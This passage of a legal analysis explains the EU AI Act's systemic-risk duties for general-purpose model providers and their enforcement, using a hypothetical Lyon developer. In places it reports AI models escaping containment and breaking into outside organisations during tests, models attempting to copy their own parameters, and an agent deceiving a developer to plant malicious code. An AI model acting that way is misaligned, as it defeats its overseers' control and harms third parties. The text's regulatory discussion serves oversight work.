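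External evaluators can only report what they find, whereas the notified bodies that examine some toys can refuse a certificate. The company can release the model over an evaluator's objections if it can justify doing so, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how the findings influenced its decision.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each specified risk, the company must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company has three tiers for biology. At the first, the model is no more helpful than a search engine. At the second, it substantially helps someone with a biology degree make a known pathogen, and at the third, it substantially helps an expert design a new one. The summer's results put the model in the second tier.

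The company must also apply a safety margin for what it may have missed, such as testing that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, or safeguards that stop working. If the students had scored just below the second tier, a sensible margin would still have put the model in that tier.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Before continuing, it must also add safety or security measures, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide whether they are now acceptable. The company's framework treats a second-tier model with no safeguards as unacceptable, so the company cannot release this model yet.

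The rule covers training as well as sales. If tests during training suggested that the company might lose control of the model, it would have to make the risk acceptable before continuing, whereas toy makers have no comparable duty for unfinished toys.

### Safeguards and security

The company now trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters that block the relevant answers, and limits some biology functions to researchers whose identity it has checked. The Chapter lists these measures as examples but doesn't prescribe any. The company's safeguards must be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, so it asks its testers to spend several weeks trying. The testers get a few useful answers, and the company improves the filters and then decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

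That decision depends on how the company releases the model. If it offered the model for download, the filters on its servers would not protect the downloaded copies, and a user could train away the refusals with very little computation. The company would have to judge the risk almost as if the safeguards did not exist, and under its own framework that risk would be unacceptable. It also could not recall the copies later. The duty to make risk acceptable can therefore amount to a ban on open release, even though nothing in the Chapter forbids publishing a model.

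The security rules are meant to stop others from releasing the model without the company's permission. Signatories must protect the model at least against insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters. The listed measures include encryption, a register of every stored copy and background checks on staff. A provider must also plan for any other attackers it expects. These should include foreign intelligence services if the model is valuable enough, although the Chapter doesn't name them.

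A model does not need this protection if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Model Report

Before release, the company must write a Safety and Security Model Report that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report also contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a rough plan for developing the model over the next six months.

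The AI Office must have access to this report by the time the model goes on the market, here 4 October. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days later, on 25 October, if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has promptly received an interim version with the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a slightly stricter deadline, telling providers that they must submit the report before release.

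The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report, and the company does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. Officials might open the full report only when the model already has millions of users. The report is therefore more like the toy maker's technical file than an application to authorise a medicine. The safeguard is that the company has committed itself in writing to reasons that the Commission can check later.

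The company must update the report when it has reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds, for example because of an incident or a large increase in the computing power available to users. If the company's own change to the model requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the update before it sells the changed version. It must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

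### Responsibility and records

The Chapter divides responsibility inside the company into four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Signatories can choose how to assign these jobs. For example, a company could satisfy the Chapter by having a board committee for oversight, heads of research and product who manage the risks their work creates, a chief risk officer who is not in charge of research or products, and an internal auditor. Small companies can use simpler arrangements.

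This is ordinary corporate governance, but the company's decision about the second tier depended on it, because someone had to be able to tell the head of product that the October launch had to wait. The Chapter also lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, a ban on retaliation against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. Its drafters thought the law did too little for these staff. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

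The company must keep descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

### One reportable incident

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, and it runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

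| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

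The company must report an incident if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model played a role, even an indirect one. It can't wait for proof. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

On 10 November 2027 the Lyon company learns that criminals have used its model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due within five days, by 15 November. It must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and what the company intends to do. If the incident remains unresolved, another report is due within four weeks of the first, by 13 December if the company filed the first on 15 November. Suppose the company closes the gap in its safeguards on 20 December, and the incident counts as resolved. The final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is then due within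 60 days, by 18 February 2028.

Even if the hospital can't admit patients for a week, the two-day deadline probably doesn't apply, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, and the hospital will recover. Requiring irreversibility is odd for an emergency deadline, since it may not be clear by the second day whether the damage is permanent. The drafters took the requirement from the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49).

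That definition refers to incidents involving AI systems and covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of rights law. It does not list cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, a signatory that discovers its model has been stolen must report the theft within five days, while a provider relying on the Act alone could argue that nothing on the statutory list has happened yet. The Code's rule is better for preventing catastrophe, because a theft can give warning before any deaths occur.

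After the incident, the company must also consider whether its reasons for accepting the cyber risk still hold. If they don't, it must update the Model Report and repeat the full assessment, and it may have to restrict the model in the meantime.

### How far companies already did this

The drafters of the Chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and much of it was already familiar to such companies. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety and security measures with documents from over a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess legal compliance, and a passage in a policy document doesn't prove that a company follows it. But the study makes it hard to argue that the drafters'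 requirements were unfamiliar to the industry.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives an example of risk tiers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared it and four other company frameworks with the Code's rule on when to proceed. A model is "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

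In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. This is roughly what the Chapter means by a safety margin.

OpenAI's framework would have needed additions to satisfy the Chapter. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, and it treated nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for research, without thresholds. The Chapter requires measurable tiers for all of these. The Code therefore requires more than at least one leading company had volunteered, though the gap is not evidence of a breach, because OpenAI published its framework three months before the final Code.

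### Who decides how much risk is too much

The provider decides what level of systemic risk is acceptable. The Lyon company chose its three tiers and the safeguards for each, and judged the result acceptable. Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't set an acceptable level, and the Chapter leaves the signatory to propose and justify one.

Other product-safety rules also rely on companies' own risk assessments. Toy makers assess the hazards of their toys, and providers of high-risk systems under the Act must judge the remaining risk acceptable, though the Act sets no numerical limit. But toy makers must also stay within published limits, for example on lead. There is no such public limit on how much help a model may give with pathogens, only the general requirement that risk be acceptable.

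Suppose a competitor in Munich sets its first serious tier at helping a government laboratory create a new pathogen. The tier is measurable, and the competitor's model has not reached it. The competitor could then sell the model with few safeguards, even if it helped biology students exactly as much as the one in Lyon. The competitor would still have to justify this to the AI Office. The justification should fail, but officials would have to explain why without a rule that sets where the tier belongs.

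Critics can fairly object that the companies are setting limits on risks that fall mostly on other people. A company earns the revenue from an early release, but if a pathogen caused a pandemic, no company could compensate the victims. Boine and Rolnick fear that self-assessment rewards whoever finds the least danger. This concern applies even more to the choice of tiers, because if a tier is lenient, even an honest test result won't hurt the company.

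The drafters did not directly explain this choice in the Chapter, but they gave some relevant reasons. They described the best methods for making these models safe as an "evolving challenge", and wanted to recognise providers that found more efficient ways to achieve the same safety. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already warned readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final text. The chairs also mentioned "challenging legal constraints". Presumably, one was that a code explains how to comply with Article 55, so outside experts could hardly add a maximum level of risk that legislators had left out.

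In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, praised the Chapter as "very outcome focused" because it leaves companies room to innovate. This is accurate for the choice of safeguards, where companies do have room and probably should. It is less convincing for the tiers, because the provider defines both the outcome and how to reach it.

The Chapter's one check on lenient tiers is that a framework must be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. If the other leading companies treat substantial help to biology graduates as a serious tier, the Munich company's framework is not at the forefront. The AI Office can compare the frameworks because it receives every signatory's without redactions. But the comparison can only identify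 a company that falls behind the others, so it would miss the problem if competition led all of them to relax their tiers together.

OpenAI's framework shows how that could begin. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI announces the change and keeps overall risk from rising meaningfully. This has some logic, since a safeguard achieves less when the same help is available elsewhere. The Chapter has no explicit exception like this, but it invites signatories to study what other models on the market can do. A provider could use that study to argue that its own model adds little risk. If several providers argued this about one another, each could be right that its own model added little while the total risk kept growing.

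A common minimum for the four specified risks would deal with most of these problems. It might require strong safeguards on any model that substantially helps someone with a biology degree make a known pathogen, and leave companies free to set stricter tiers. A harmonised standard could contain such a minimum, much as the toy standards define a choking hazard. The minimum would be hard to write because two laboratories can test the same model and disagree about what counts as substantial help. It would also need frequent revision.

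It would also suit an internal-market law better than the present arrangement. The Lyon and Munich providers sell equally dangerous models to the same customers, but only one pays for filters and identity checks, because the other has exempted itself from them.

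## How compliance is shown and enforced

Providers set their own risk tiers, so the AI Office's review of their reasoning matters a great deal. Most providers rely on the Code of Practice to show the Office that they comply, although the Code carries less legal weight than the harmonised standards that toy makers use.

### What following the Code proves

Article 53(4) sets out how providers can show that they comply with the basic duties, and Article 55(2) does the same for the systemic-risk duties in nearly identical terms. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice. Once there is a standard, a provider that meets it is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

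The presumption matters when a company and officials disagree. If the Lyon company met a harmonised standard on testing for biological risks, officials who thought its tests inadequate would first have to overcome the presumption. Following the Code instead would give the company a good argument but no presumption.

In practice, the Code protects a company better than this suggests. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so it would struggle to convince a court that a company broke Article 55 by faithfully following the Code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Article 101 requires it to take their commitments into account when setting fines.

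The Commission can fine a company that signs the Code only for breaching the Act, not for breaking a commitment in the Code. Suppose the Lyon company discovers that someone has stolen its model and reports the theft after three weeks instead of five days. It has broken a commitment, but theft is not on the Act's list of serious incidents, so the Commission would need another ground for a fine, such as inadequate cybersecurity. The company could, however, no longer cite the Code as proof that it handles incidents properly.

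If the company had never signed, it would have the same duties under Article 55 but would have to justify its methods without relying on the Code. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Code is therefore the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. This is understandable, since the AI Office has no other text of comparable detail, but it makes the Code slightly less voluntary than the term suggests.

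### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Work on the Code began in September 2024 under thirteen independent experts, who ran four working groups. Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The fourth group covered transparency and copyright. Three drafts were open to comment from nearly a thousand companies, researchers, civil-society groups and others, including the companies that would have to follow the Code.

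The experts delivered the final text of the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate. The process took less than a year, much less than a European technical standard usually takes. It was faster partly because the chairs could settle disputes themselves, whereas European standards bodies need the approval of their national members. This difference is also a fair reason to give the Code less legal effect than a standard.

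Most of the leading Western developers have signed. The Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The first list, in August 2025, also included Amazon, IBM and Cohere, but no large Chinese developer.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The company called the copyright provisions overreach but said that it supported AI safety, so the rules on catastrophic risk were the part of the Code it found easiest to accept.

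Meta announced in July 2025 that it would sign none of the Code, and does not appear to have changed its position since.

### Whether the Code exceeds the Act

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He did not identify a particular measure. The Code's requirement to use independent outside evaluators is a good test of his claim, because outside evaluations are costly and the Act's position on them is fairly clear.

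Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testers, but the Code requires qualified external ones, with two exceptions. Meta is therefore right that the Code requires more than the Act on this point.

"Far beyond the scope" is still an exaggeration. The measure concerns model evaluation, which Article 55 expressly requires. Under Article 56, codes should cover "at least" the Act's obligations, which suggests the legislators were prepared for the codes to go further. Any company that objects to the measure can decline to sign the code.

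Meta's case would be much stronger if the Commission began to treat the Code's additions as binding on everyone, and there are signs that it might. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts for testing. Neither Article 55 nor recital 114 supports such an unqualified claim.

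A narrower version of her view is defensible. If nearly all leading developers use outside testers, internal testing alone may no longer count as state of the art. This is plausible for biological risks, since outside specialists may know things that an AI company's staff do not. But the Commission would have to show this in each case, and a non-signatory with excellent internal tests ought to win.

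### From a question to a recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks between officials and providers about the providers' practices, as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The formal powers are for cases where these talks are not enough.

Suppose that in January 2028, after criminals have used the Lyon company's model against a hospital, officials doubt that the repaired safeguards work. Talks do not resolve those doubts, so the AI Office uses its formal powers.

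Enforcement would usually begin with a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company must supply this information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but it remains responsible for what they write.

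If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts. In this case, the experts attack the company's filters for several weeks and twice get the model to help them enter a simulated hospital network.

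Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

Before each of these steps, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the Lyon company offers to limit some security functions to customers whose identity it has checked, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, which is quicker for both sides than a dispute over a recall.

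Under Article 93, the Commission cannot order better safeguards against a systemic risk until it has evaluated the model, even if the company's own answers are damning. Somewhat oddly, it can order a recall, which is far more drastic, without an evaluation, provided the recall is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence. The strongest measures all concern a model's availability on the market, and none expressly lets the Commission order a company to stop training a model.

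### The scientific panel

The scientific panel can also prompt the AI Office to act. It consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission appointed them in June 2026, ten months after the model duties began to apply.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could draw attention to a distilled model that has become very capable without crossing the computation threshold. The panel must give reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. No alert had become public by early December 2026.

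The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its own work. Without such requests, outside scientists see only what companies choose to publish.

### Product law and competition law

The EU took these powers from product-safety and competition enforcement. National market surveillance authorities have long tested products and removed dangerous ones from sale. In cartel and monopoly cases, the Commission itself investigates large companies, sends them written questions, negotiates commitments and imposes fines based on turnover.

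| Power over model providers | Closest precedent | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by the Commission itself | Competition law | The Commission, not a national authority, deals directly with the company |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Competition law | Much of the wording matches the EU's 2003 competition regulation, including the rule on lawyers |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Product law | Authorities examine the product as well as the paperwork |
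| Risk-reduction measures (Article 93) | Product law | Authorities can require a company to correct a product |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Competition law | The company offers a remedy and the Commission closes the case |
| Restriction, withdrawal and recall (Article 93) | Product law | Authorities take a dangerous product off the market |
| Fines based on worldwide turnover (Article 101) | Competition law | The ceiling rises with the size of the company |
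| Scientific panel's alerts (Article 90) | No close match in either | |

The competition powers suit an industry with a few very large companies that know much more about their products than officials do. However, these powers can be slow to take effect. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, whose procedures also resemble those of competition law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission had opened its first investigations of Google under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024. A developer might replace its best model several times in that time. The powers from product law therefore matter more in an emergency, since a fine for last year's model does not address the risks of the model now on sale.

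Articles 91 to 93 do not let the AI Office inspect a provider's premises over a general-purpose AI model, although competition officials and market inspectors both have powers of on-site inspection. The 2026 amendments let the Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people there, but Mondaq, a website for articles by law firms, describes this power only in connection with AI systems under the Office's supervision. Officials could apparently inspect a company's offices because of its chatbot but not because of the model inside it. The two would be hard to separate during a visit, and a company could object to questions about how it trained the model.

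### The size of a fine

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover for using AI in ways the Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation. Some reports give 7% as the maximum, but that ceiling does not apply to breaches of Chapter V.

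Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it a chance to respond to preliminary findings. The same maximum fine applies whether the provider ignored a systemic risk, refused access to a model or gave a misleading answer. In competition law, the maximum is 10% of turnover for a cartel but only 1% for a misleading answer. It makes sense for the AI Act to punish misleading answers this severely, because the AI Office depends on what providers tell it.

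A maximum fine of 3% of annual sales may not deter a company that is racing its competitors. If delaying a release would cost the company 10% of its annual sales, it would lose less by paying the fine. An order to restrict or withdraw the model would be a much stronger deterrent, because the company would lose the sales it had hoped to gain.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn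 on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the mistake.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security, including protection against people and AI that might interfere with a model, the use of independent evaluators, and monitoring after release. The others concerned how companies comply with EU copyright law and what content they used to train their models.

More than 30 companies received a request, but reports differ on whether this figure covers both the safety and copyright requests. Mondaq's article applies it to the copyright requests alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave it as the total for both in a statement on 1 September. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć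 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her rounded figures fit a total of just over 30.

The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and some were Chinese. The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among them by 9 October.

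Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase comes from competition law, where a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq's article describes a similar distinction in the AI Act's rules on systems. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to answer, so a company that ignored the request because of its title would risk a fine from the Commission.

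Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law or been accused of doing so. The AI Office also enclosed guidance with the safety requests to explain how it expects outside evaluations to be done.

### What followed up to December

The Commission took a sharper tone in September. According to etailment, a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. By then the Commission was dealing with break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests. It is disputed whether the Act covers those tests.

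Press accounts in October described the requests to the two companies as questions about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), for example, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's account in Lisbon, however, suggests that the August requests asked about general safety practices and that the specific questions about the incidents followed on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the incident questions to October, but Virkkunen's date is more reliable.

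The scientific panel contributed to the November questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

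According to Euronext, an official said shortly before the enforcement powers took effect that both companies had told the Commission about some incidents before they became public. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, stricter reporting deadlines would help only partly, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

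OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Office was quick to ask questions, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a formal investigation, an order or a fine against any model provider.

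### Staff, laboratories and money

Critics doubt that the AI Office can do much more than ask questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In a November open letter, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

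Virkkunen answered such doubts in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. It also gets help from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in the Commission. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the unit has about four people for each company that received the safety questions.

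The Commission's other answer was that its new powers would make cooperation compulsory, which was a real improvement. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training content. Access to models also depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes talks with OpenAI over access, at a time when the Commission had not yet decided which EU bodies would receive it. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a company that withholds information or access.

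Besides the scientific panel, the Commission has added a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who supports model testing. It also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report violations, much as the drafters of the Safety and Security Chapter had recommended. Four officials can't watch everything that happens inside a company with thousands of employees, so a well-placed insider may reveal more than another request for information would.

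Testing capacity is less developed. In September the Commission was still working on its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models. In 2025 it had issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside technical assistance on AI safety. The Commission says part of that work concerns the safety and security of AI agents. The sum is modest for work on several kinds of catastrophic risk, especially since Virkkunen says evaluating advanced models is becoming harder and takes much expertise and time.

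About forty specialists are probably enough to read ten companies' Model Reports closely. They could notice a missing test, a lenient risk tier or a contradiction between two documents. They would find it much harder to discover that a company's tests had failed to bring out a dangerous ability, because somebody would have to run better tests.

The Commission can hire experts to do that, but for biological risks it would compete with providers for the same few evaluators. An evaluator that the Lyon company paid in the summer could hardly act as the Commission's independent expert on the same model in the winter. The Commission could avoid some of these conflicts by reserving evaluators in advance or training its own.

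Its test environments will also have to contain the models. Wright reports that in July 2026, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and deceived a developer to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving their network and contained the incident within about an hour.

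## Placing on the market: whether the duties reach models before release

The Commission can enforce Chapter V only for models that the Act covers, and coverage usually depends on whether a provider has placed the model on the EU market. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations while the companies were testing them. Because this happened during testing, lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied.

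### Three terms from product law

Article 3 of the Act defines three terms taken from product law. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, directly to the organisation that will use it or for the provider's own use in the EU.

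The company in Lyon that plans to release a model on 4 October 2027 will place it on the market when it lets its first EU customer use it that day. If the company's own engineers start using a coding assistant built on the model in July, the company will have put the assistant into service three months earlier.

Under these definitions, only systems can be put into service. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Most of the disagreement about unreleased models comes from this difference.

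*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) interprets the terms using the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The guide describes a commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and says that a product is put into service when an end user in the EU first uses it for its intended purpose. Putting into service matters for products that nobody sells. A factory that builds a machine for its own production line never places it on the market, but EU machinery law still applies because it expressly covers own use. Where a law has no such provision, the Blue Guide treats a product made for the manufacturer's own use as not placed on the market.

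A company can place a model on the market without offering it to everyone. The Decoder reported that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies in spring 2026. Supplying it to just one of them for use in the EU, even free of charge, would probably place it on the EU market, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. If all the partners used the model only in the United States, it would not have reached the EU market.

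### Why the market is a late starting point

A painted toy train on the maker's workbench endangers hardly anyone. The maker can still change the paint, and worker-safety law protects the staff who handle it. Once the trains are in shops, the maker no longer controls where they go, and inspectors have a finished product to examine. It makes sense for product law to start applying at that point, especially when the law's purpose is to help goods move between countries.

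A model can do harm before its release. Someone could steal it as soon as training has given it a dangerous ability. Testers may switch off its safeguards and give it hacking tools, so it would be at its most dangerous if it escaped during a test. Staff may use a model for months before any customer does. According to documents that Pistillo cites, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

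Pistillo is particularly interested in companies that use their models to build better models. Such a model may need access to the company's code, computing power and even security mechanisms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini models, has already made training those models more efficient. If a company lost control of such an agent, never having sold it would not reduce the damage.

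According to the news agency AWP, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Keeping it off the market would protect the public from customers who might misuse it. But if the Act covers only marketed models, the company could still use the model itself without having to assess its risks.

People often confuse what a company must do before releasing a model with whether the Act covers a model that the company keeps for itself.

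### Models on their way to release

The Act clearly calls for some work before release, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before the main training run. The Code of Practice likewise calls on signatories to manage risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission takes the view that this lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to develop the model belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. For the Lyon company, the lifecycle would start when the main run begins, in May 2027 or soon after. Small experiments before that would not count.

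Other parts of the Act suggest that the duties do not reach models before release. According to recital 97, the duties for models apply "once" the provider has placed them on the market. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on systems or models before their provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describes the duties as those of providers that place models on the market.

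These provisions are compatible if a provider's duties begin only when it releases the model but cover the model's whole lifecycle, including development. On this reading, if the Lyon company abandons its model in September, it has not breached Article 55, however careless it was. If it releases the model in October, it must be able to show that it assessed and reduced the risks of development, which it can't do if it only began that work in October. A serious failure in July could therefore put the company in breach from the day of release.

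This is probably the best reading of the text. It gives Article 2(8) an effect, because officials cannot interrupt the training in July, and it gives the word "development" in Article 55 a meaning. But the timing is poor for preventing catastrophe, because the Commission can act on a dangerous training run only after the run has ended and the company has decided to sell the result.

Under the Commission's idea of a single lifecycle, the Act's duties could also reach new versions before release, which could matter more in practice. Toy law treats every toy train as a separate product, but the guidelines treat a retrained version of a model already on sale as the same model. A company testing the new version would then be testing a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) would no longer exempt that testing. Companies often develop several releases from one pre-training run, so a version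 with a new name may still count as the same model.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use.

Pistillo calls this an open question but argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. He begins with AI systems and finds four possible routes in Article 2(1):

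- **Own use.** The Act covers providers that put systems into service, and the definition includes own use in the EU. A developer that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Paris seems to fit.
- **Commercial use.** A company's use of a system in its own business might count as use in the course of a commercial activity, and so as placing on the market. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, for example, defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business.
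- **Deployers in the EU.** The Act also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, if they are in the EU. A developer with European staff could be one.
- **Output used in the EU.** The Act covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. This might include a research agent in California whose results go to engineers in Dublin.

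The argument from own use is the best of these because it follows the words of the definition. Pistillo himself has doubts about the argument from commercial use. It stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service", and conflicts with the Blue Guide's treatment of products made for own use.

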